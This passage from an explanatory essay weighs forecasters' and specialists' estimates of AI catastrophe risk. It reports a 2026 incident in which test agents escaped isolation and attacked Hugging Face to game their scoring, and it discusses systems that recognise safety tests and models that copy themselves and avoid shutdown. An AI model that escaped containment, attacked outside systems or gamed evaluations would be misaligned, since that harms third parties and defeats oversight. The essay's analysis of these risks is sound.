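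The question of whether training gives systems harmful goals falls somewhere in between. Specialists get quick feedback from experiments on today's systems, but none from systems that don't exist yet. The feedback they do get may also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician of the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Something similar could happen to a developer who trains a system until it passes every safety test. If the system has learned to recognise tests, the developer will wrongly take each pass as evidence that it is safe. A specialist who keeps inventing stranger tests until a system misbehaves could overestimate the danger.

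Experts have no feedback to learn from on the final outcome. Irving (2026) makes this point in the title of his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, where he repeats his estimate of about 50%. The lack of feedback is a good reason for concern, but it also means that Irving can't have learned from experience how accurate his estimate is.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A layperson should therefore ask what a forecaster has been right about.

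### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far is the 2022 forecasting tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts as participants. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each superforecaster group then joined an expert group for a second round of debate. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

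The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, which scored about as well as a participant in the bottom 3%.

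This equality did not hold for the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
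| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. We can estimate how strongly this favors the experts by treating each group's forecasts as a theory of how fast AI improves, then dividing the probability experts gave each of the four results by the probability superforecasters gave it. The ratios lie between about 2 and 4. Their product is 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' theory if the results were independent, but the same improvement in language models explains most of them. If the four count as only one independent result, the ratio is about 3.

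The climate questions are a reason for caution even with the 3. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may simply expect their own field to advance quickly, as AI did in this period.

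Even the experts forecast too little growth in spending on AI training. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of this spending with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch estimated annual growth at between 34% and 91%. The superforecasters' forecasts ranged from about 6% to 11%, and the experts' from about 6% to just under 20%. Over eight years, growth of 20% a year multiplies spending by a little more than four, while growth of 34% multiplies it by about ten. The experts in this comparison included people who study existential risk in general, so a professional interest in catastrophe did not prevent them from expecting slow growth.

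None of these questions was about alignment. Their results affect estimates of the risk mainly by making rapid progress seem more likely. On the LEAP experts' conditional figures, more than doubling the chance of rapid progress raised the risk estimate for 2100 only from about 4% to 6%, an increase too small to make a superforecaster as pessimistic as Irving.

### No link between accuracy and worry

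The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. *Forecasting AI Progress (2020)*, a research agenda, had already asked whether people who are right about the near future are more likely to be right about the distant future. The experts consulted for it ranked the validation of forecasts as both the most important question and the most feasible to study. In the tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

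In this tournament, the superforecasters did not forecast better than the experts overall, and the more accurate participants did not give consistently lower (or higher) estimates of risk. This undermines the popular argument that a layperson should adopt the superforecasters' low estimates because superforecasters have proved to be better forecasters.

It would be a mistake to conclude that accuracy has nothing to do with judgement about risk. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, and luck pulls a correlation towards zero. In the standard formula,

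observed correlation = true correlation × √r

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If r is 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.2, the observed correlation will be about 0.14. With 169 people, a correlation needs to reach roughly 0.15 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship in either direction.

The participants were also much alike in skill, and a comparison among people who are nearly all good forecasters can't show much about the value of forecasting skill. Similarly, height is useful in basketball but hardly predicts who scores most among professionals, because teams seldom hire short players. And a score that combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons is a rough measure of how well somebody understands AI.

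The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

### The success of simple rules

Two simple algorithms did at least as well as the typical individual in the tournament. One predicted no change, and the other predicted that the current trend would continue. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

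Human inconsistency probably contributed too. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. A researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models had no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same rule every time. Combining several people's forecasts also removes some of this inconsistency. The median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though it did not clearly beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

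The success of "no change" gives very little support to low estimates of catastrophe. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who always says 0% has a 97% chance of a perfect record over three years. For the rare events that matter most here, we can't tell from a few years of results whether a forecaster is right or off by a factor of ten.

The two rules also conflict when applied to AI. Someone who expects the absence of catastrophes to continue predicts safety, while someone who extends the trend in capabilities predicts systems far more powerful than any that people have used safely. A layperson can't follow both rules without deciding whether more capable systems will eventually cause a catastrophe.

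### Forecasts since 2022

Other forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the same direction. Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that results on the MATH benchmark fell far out in the tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. One would expect this if learning from feedback about AI requires some knowledge of AI, though one experiment can't establish that.

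We can use LEAP to see whether people have learned since. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score that AI systems would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

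Progress that experts expected to take five years had apparently taken a few weeks. But a reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in all. The experts had expected about two solved problems, so their forecast was still clearly wrong, but on a test this small a moderate improvement can look dramatic as a percentage.

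The panel did somewhat better the next spring. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a system can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast for December and less than half an hour below the other two.

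In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected systems to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters also put AGI slightly earlier, in 2047 rather than 2050, if it arrives this century. LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, since the system must beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Describing superforecasters as the group that expects little from AI was fair in 2022 but is now out of date.

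Superforecasters' views on AI's importance have also moved towards the experts'. The panel rates how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. That halved the gap in nine months. A superforecaster who gives a low estimate of catastrophe today therefore can't base it on the assumption that AI will hardly matter, as was perhaps possible in 2022.

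The AI Impacts surveys show the longest run of revisions. Portfolio lists the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. Over eight years, that date moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

These forecasts haven't resolved, so nobody can call them wrong yet, but the pattern of revisions is suspicious. People who take proper account of what they know should be surprised in both directions about equally often, so their revisions shouldn't be predictable. A layperson who can safely bet that the next survey will give a date earlier than 2042 should already believe in an earlier date. However, there have been only three revisions, and most of the movement came in one of them, between 2022 and 2023, when language models surprised almost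 everyone. Each survey also reached a different set of researchers.

Errors in the other direction are easy to find among people who run AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel still thought AGI was decades away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things would exist by 2026 or 2027, a period that has not yet ended. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress. The update's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", suggests that the group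 had doubted that date.

A sensible correction is to expect AI to improve somewhat faster than the median expert predicts, and to give little weight to the most dramatic predicted dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, analyses a survey that now runs every year, so a layperson can check whether the correction is still needed.

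### The longest record among specialists

Most specialists have made few forecasts that anyone can score. Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about dangerous technology since the 1990s, and people argued at length about his record two months after his pessimistic essay of April 2022. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel takes the danger seriously himself, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits.

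Two of his examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

A third prediction looks wrong so far. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement, with a few deep insights and little computing power, producing an AI that would rewrite itself and abruptly transform the world. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of both. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel grants that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points.

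Garfinkel's remaining examples are not really forecasts. He thinks Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had gaps too large to justify his roughly 50% credence in doom at the time. He also criticises Yudkowsky for relying on a theorem about rational choice that may imply little about real AI systems, and for never publicly taking account of his failed predictions. Garfinkel later said that he might drop the theorem example, and that he should have argued more fully for his conclusion about deference.

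He said openly that he picked the examples because they looked bad, and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. How much this selection matters depends on how many predictions he had to choose from. If someone makes only three predictions, each with a justified 90% confidence, all three will fail once in a thousand times. But if they make thirty, three failures are what we should expect. Nobody has counted Yudkowsky's predictions, so the list can't show how overconfident he is. It does show that he was once very sure of an imminent extinction that didn't happen, and what he says now is uncomfortably similar.

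The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly. In his view, anyone who makes big claims will have a mixed record, and most people without one have never said anything bold enough to be wrong. Yudkowsky helped originate the case for AI risk when hardly anyone took it seriously, and many capable people have since moved towards his position. Ngo thought this counted for more than anything on Garfinkel's list. He added that such audits favour people who repeat the consensus over people who report their independent impressions, and that if everyone defers to the first group, nobody supplies new ideas.

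Garfinkel replied that whether someone is an unusually innovative thinker is a separate question from whether their credences deserve unusual weight. He later added that being early can even be a bad sign, since people can reach a conclusion before everybody else by being too confident on thin evidence. People who first dismissed a danger and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example is Holden Karnofsky, who publicly doubted AI risk, later took it seriously, and explained in writing why he had been wrong.

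The two disagree less than their tone suggests, because Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident. He would correct for this and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. He doubts that the exact percentages matter much, since doubling or halving someone's credence rarely changes which projects deserve money. Another participant gave a case where they do matter. Preventing deadly pandemics keeps more than half its value if AI has less than a 50% chance of killing everyone, but if the chance is 99.99%, it can help in only one future out of 10,000.

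For a layperson trying to settle on a probability, Garfinkel has the better argument. Yudkowsky's originality is a reason to read his arguments, but it provides little support for near-certainty. However, the objection applies only to Yudkowsky. It is no reason to lower the estimates of specialists like Hubinger or Nanda, who have not made those predictions and whose figures are far less extreme.

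### Do the incidents of 2026 confirm the predictions?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and how to game it.

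Whether the July attack proved the specialists right, as many people thought, depends on which of their predictions is meant. Specialists have long warned that a system trained to score well will exploit any gap between the score and what its developers wanted. The attack is a spectacular example, but the warning was hardly controversial. Machine learning researchers of all opinions had watched systems cheat at games and tests for years, so a sceptic could also have expected more cheating.

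Specialists made a bolder prediction, based on instrumental convergence, that capable systems would take harmful steps nobody had asked for. The incident fits this fairly well, since the agents attacked an outside company as a means to an end. The specialists deserve more credit for this prediction, though about half of Field's respondents also expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

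The prediction that matters most for extinction is that AI systems will acquire lasting goals of their own, hide them, and take control irreversibly. The attack provides little evidence for this, because beating a test is a narrow aim and the agents were already in an exercise about attacking computers. The same behaviour would be much more alarming from a system asked to do the accounts.

To calculate a likelihood ratio for the incident, we would need to know how probable each side thought it was beforehand, and it seems nobody asked them. Suppose specialists would have given a 60% chance of an unauthorised attack of this kind by the end of 2026, and sceptics 30%. Then the incident favours the specialists' view by two to one, and someone who gave that view 5% should move to about 9.5%. If sceptics would have said 50%, the ratio is only 1.2, and the 5% rises to about 6%. These figures are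 invented, but 50% may be closer to what superforecasters would have said, since only weeks before the attack the median superforecaster on LEAP had given a 70% chance to a far more harmful AI-driven event by 2050. The incident counts more heavily against sceptics who had trusted isolation and monitoring to contain dangerous behaviour before it affected anyone outside.

The same reasoning limits how much specialists themselves should learn from it. A specialist who was certain something like this would happen has no reason to become more worried because it did. Chivers quotes Paul Christiano as saying in September that he *now* sees a meaningful risk of losing control very soon. If the summer's events helped change his mind, he had not been certain they would happen.

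Either side can easily claim in hindsight that it expected what happened, so predictions are more useful if they are made before the next generation of systems arrives. For example, specialists and sceptics could write down how likely they think it is that unauthorised actions will become more frequent per task as systems become more capable, and that they will occur in ordinary office work rather than only in tests that involve hacking. If their probabilities differed, a layperson would have a track record on control within a year or two.

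## Finding what the disagreement turns on

If specialists and superforecasters disagree because each side knows something the other doesn't, a long conversation should bring them closer. The 2022 tournament was a first test of this. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few changed their minds, even among the most active.

Some participants blamed the format. They had argued mainly in written comments, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Another suspected that dividing people into teams had made them stubborn. Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% versus 19%). The tournament therefore left open whether the disagreement would persist after better discussion.

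### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which had 22 participants, half of them "sceptics" and half "concerned".

The sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the Institute wanted people likely to put that chance above 10%. It began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI.

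The Institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is no evidence of how far specialists and superforecasters disagree in general. The funder's staff knew who could argue the case for danger well, so poor advocacy probably doesn't explain the result. But people recommended by one foundation may also share sources and friends.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned group had no comparable programme on the sceptics' arguments.

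Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
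| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Measured in odds, the sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. Little of even this small movement came from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had responded more seriously than these participants had expected to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. A little convergence is also normal when researchers select people for their extreme answers and then ask them again.

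### Did they understand each other?

The two groups seem to have understood each other's arguments, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. At the end, the Institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group gave much the same arguments for scepticism as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned group's case equally well, listing the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the incentives for developers to be careless.

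Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger went further and rejected the explanation, though he granted that readers might disagree. He also saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, but nobody has tried, so there is no evidence that they wouldn't have. Listing an opponent's arguments is also a fairly easy test of understanding, since a student can summarise a theory correctly without seeing why anyone finds it compelling. Some participants did complain that the other side had misunderstood them.

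### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the disputed claim. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, so that the answers could start to settle the argument. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas. The Institute turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four others.

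A good crux needs to be uncertain and to matter whichever way it turns out. In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give, a concerned participant at 25% sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. These average back to the starting point:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

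They have to. Someone who would become more worried whatever the answer was should already be more worried.

To score a crux, write C for the catastrophe and K for the crux event, and measure a person's uncertainty about a claim of probability p by

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. The share of the person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove is

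1 − [P(K) × H(P(C | K)) + P(not K) × H(P(C | not K))] / H(P(C))

A perfect forecast of whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%. The example scores about 5%, even though the participant's estimate would fall by three quarters if the event happened.

Real participants did about as well as this. The median person's best question scored 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. Those figures are probably too high, because when people make dozens of quick guesses, each person's best question will score highest partly through lucky errors. The quick guesses were also unstable. The concerned group's median for one event was 40% after ten minutes' thought and 25% after an hour's, though the questions were worded almost identically.

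The sceptics' small expected changes needn't be a sign of closed minds, because a low starting estimate limits how much they can consistently expect it to rise. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

### The best crux, and the worst

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't settle the question, because breaking out of a test and into another company's systems doesn't demonstrate all three abilities.

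Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of "yes" | Risk now | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two sides now differ by 22.7 percentage points. They would differ by about 30 if the answer to the question were yes, and by about 19 if it were no. Using a compromise of 22% for the chance of a yes, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink to 21.5 points. A plain weighted average gives 21.7, but they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Either way, answering one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks is expected to narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

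Even that reduction depends on using the compromise probability. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15% it falls to 20.9. Yael expects to keep the same estimate on average, as any consistent forecaster must, while Blake expects Yael's estimate to fall. Each thinks the next few years will probably fit what they already believe, so neither can promise the other much change in advance.

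Some answers would drive the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Neither group thought this likely, so the answer would probably be no, which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the sceptics' estimates unchanged. A no now looks even more likely, as Christiano and Soares both sounded thoroughly alarmed in September 2026.

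The sceptics also listened to their own side. Their most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would move their own estimate to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect participants assumed that whatever convinced people they trusted would probably convince them too, rather than planning to copy their friends. An outsider who belongs to neither group has to decide whom to trust before making the same assumption.

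Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither group's median forecast of catastrophe would change if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the US government required tests before companies deployed AI systems, or if AI became a partisan issue. The groups' forecasts of whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any single year by 2070 didn't overlap, with medians of 2% and 43%. But ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Following the economic news therefore probably won't help a layperson decide between the two groups.

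### Disagreement about when

The groups' long-term expectations explain more of the gap than their short-term ones, which explain little. Both groups thought "powerful AI" was about equally likely to exist by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The term meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when the Institute asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

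Sceptics gave several reasons why one might not quickly follow the other. The last few per cent of tasks could be the hardest, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software. Companies or governments might choose not to deploy what they had built. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

The Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

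| When one of these happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians of separate answers, so the columns needn't add up.) Many sceptics evidently do expect trouble from AI, but later. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

But the near-agreement in the bottom row is weaker than it looks. The wider definition alone reduces the difference before 2100 from a factor of about 170 to less than 5, because it includes outcomes that humanity could recover from. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so a sceptic's 30% may express little more than a feeling that a lot can happen in that time.

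### Locating the gap step by step

Joe Carlsmith's six premises offer another way to find where people disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
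| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making ones that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
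| All six | 5% |

He later raised his estimate of the overall risk to more than 10%. In 2023 he also published superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises, which implied a lower overall risk than his.

The collaboration asked different questions, but its medians allow a rough division of the same kind. Subtracting the chance that powerful AI exists but stays undeployed from the chance that it exists leaves a 70% chance of deployment for the sceptics and 84% for the concerned. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%. If every existential catastrophe involves both deployment and deaths on this scale, the final estimates divide as follows.

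| Step | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build powerful AI and deploy it widely by 2100 | 70% | 84% | 1.2 |
| AI then kills over 60% of humanity | 1.4% | 38% | 27 |
| That becomes an existential catastrophe | 12% | 63% | 5.2 |
| All three | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |

The inputs are medians from different questions, so only the rough sizes matter. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive explains hardly any of the gap. The difficulty of killing the last survivors, which sceptics stressed heavily, accounts for a factor of about five. Most of the gap is in the middle row, which corresponds roughly to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises and part of his fifth. It combines three disagreements: whether AI systems will have goals that lead them to harm people, whether anyone will stop them, and how far beyond human ability they will be by 2100.

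Sceptics argued that an AI could have almost any goal, and that few of these goals involve killing people. It might ignore us and do pure mathematics, for example. They also argued that deception and violence use up resources and are risky for whoever tries them, and that a system trained on human writing may absorb human values along with the language. Concerned participants replied that a system needn't care about people to destroy them. It could treat them as a threat to its control of resources, or use up what they need to live. They added that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without acquiring the values behind it, and that one cautious developer can't stop another from acting recklessly.

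Blake answered that nobody tries to exterminate every last cockroach. This is a reasonable argument about the bottom step, since it suggests that some people would survive. It is less reassuring about the middle step, because humans have destroyed most of the habitat of many animals they had nothing against. The concerned side has the stronger argument here, but only if AI systems come to pursue large goals of their own. Both groups had mostly theoretical arguments about whether that would happen, and the sceptics distrusted arguments of that kind.

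### Which outcome needs explaining?

That distrust is part of the last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered, a difference in outlook that extends beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that arguments with many steps could predict how it will change. Concerned participants were more willing to accept the conclusions of such arguments, and their starting point was the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

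One concerned participant called the two habits "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 30% given the ones before. The risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before. The chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the risk is about 67%. Each individual figure seems reasonable, but anyone who writes only one list may attribute the result to careful analysis when much of it came from choosing which outcome to break into steps. A default-failure reader could object that Carlsmith's table lists only the steps to disaster. A layperson should try both lists and be wary of both results if they differ greatly.

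The 2022 tournament is some evidence that the disagreement reflects a general outlook. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which would be odd if the dispute were only about machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute also mentions possible personality differences. The sceptics were better at meeting deadlines, and early reviewers wondered whether the concerned group was more open to new experience. Each side had only eleven people, so these personality differences are no more than guesses.

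Karger thinks the study favours the explanations based on long-term expectations and outlook over the other two. The evidence for outlook is mostly quotations, though, and the participants' failure to converge adds little to it, because reading and discussion gave them few new facts about the future of AI. People who disagreed only about such facts would also have stayed roughly where they were.

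### Has anyone done better since?

Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in a journal in 2025, reports the same collaboration, so it isn't a second test. Adversarial collaborations elsewhere in science have a slightly better record. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed 13 of them. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. The collaborations usually produced a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The survey included only people who finished, and most of them could run an experiment to test their rival theories, which people arguing about 2100 can't do.

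The closest thing to a newer crux is the pace of AI progress up to 2030. The LEAP experts' risk estimates for 2100 are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and ignores the scenarios in between, learning the pace would remove about 8% of their uncertainty by the measure above. That matches the best questions of 2023, and the pace of progress is simpler to follow in the news. But these estimates only show how one group would react to events. To learn whether rapid progress would bring the two sides together, someone would have to put the same conditional questions to alignment specialists and sceptics. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison with a better result than the METR question.

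### What a few evenings of study can achieve

Eighty hours of argument barely moved the sceptics, but ten hours could still be worthwhile for a layperson. The participants already held firm views, and the sceptics had spent part of the previous summer debating the same subject. Someone who has never heard the arguments can learn far more from their first ten hours than the participants did from another 80.

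The result suggests caution about sudden conversions. A reader who starts at 5% would move to about 6% if they multiplied their odds by the sceptics' factor of 1.2, and to about 4% if they used the concerned group's 0.75. A reader who goes from 5% to 50% over a weekend has multiplied their odds by 19. They may be right, and the sceptics may have been stubborn, but they are claiming to be overwhelmingly persuaded by arguments that eleven careful people studied for weeks, could summarise accurately and still didn't accept. The same caution applies to a worried reader who is completely reassured by one sceptical essay.

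A layperson with a few evenings to spend would do better to study the middle row of the table than to ask whether powerful AI is coming, since the two groups hardly differ on that. They can write down a probability for each step, then choose one event that might happen by 2030 and write down what their estimate would become if it happened and if it didn't. The average of those two figures, weighted by how likely the event is, should equal the original estimate. If it doesn't, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and the layperson can discover that without knowing any machine learning.

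## How far to rely on the outside view or on one's own judgement

Suppose a layperson who has spent a few evenings on the arguments puts the risk at 50% by their own reasoning, but would put it at 10% if they followed people who know more. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how much your own estimate should count once you know somebody else's, although they mostly started from an easier case, in which the two people are equals.

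### When equals disagree

The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends in a restaurant who each work out each person's share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times and have been right equally often. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. This is an example of conciliationism, the view that you should move towards the opinion of an epistemic peer who disagrees with you. A peer is someone with the same information as you and the same ability to judge it.

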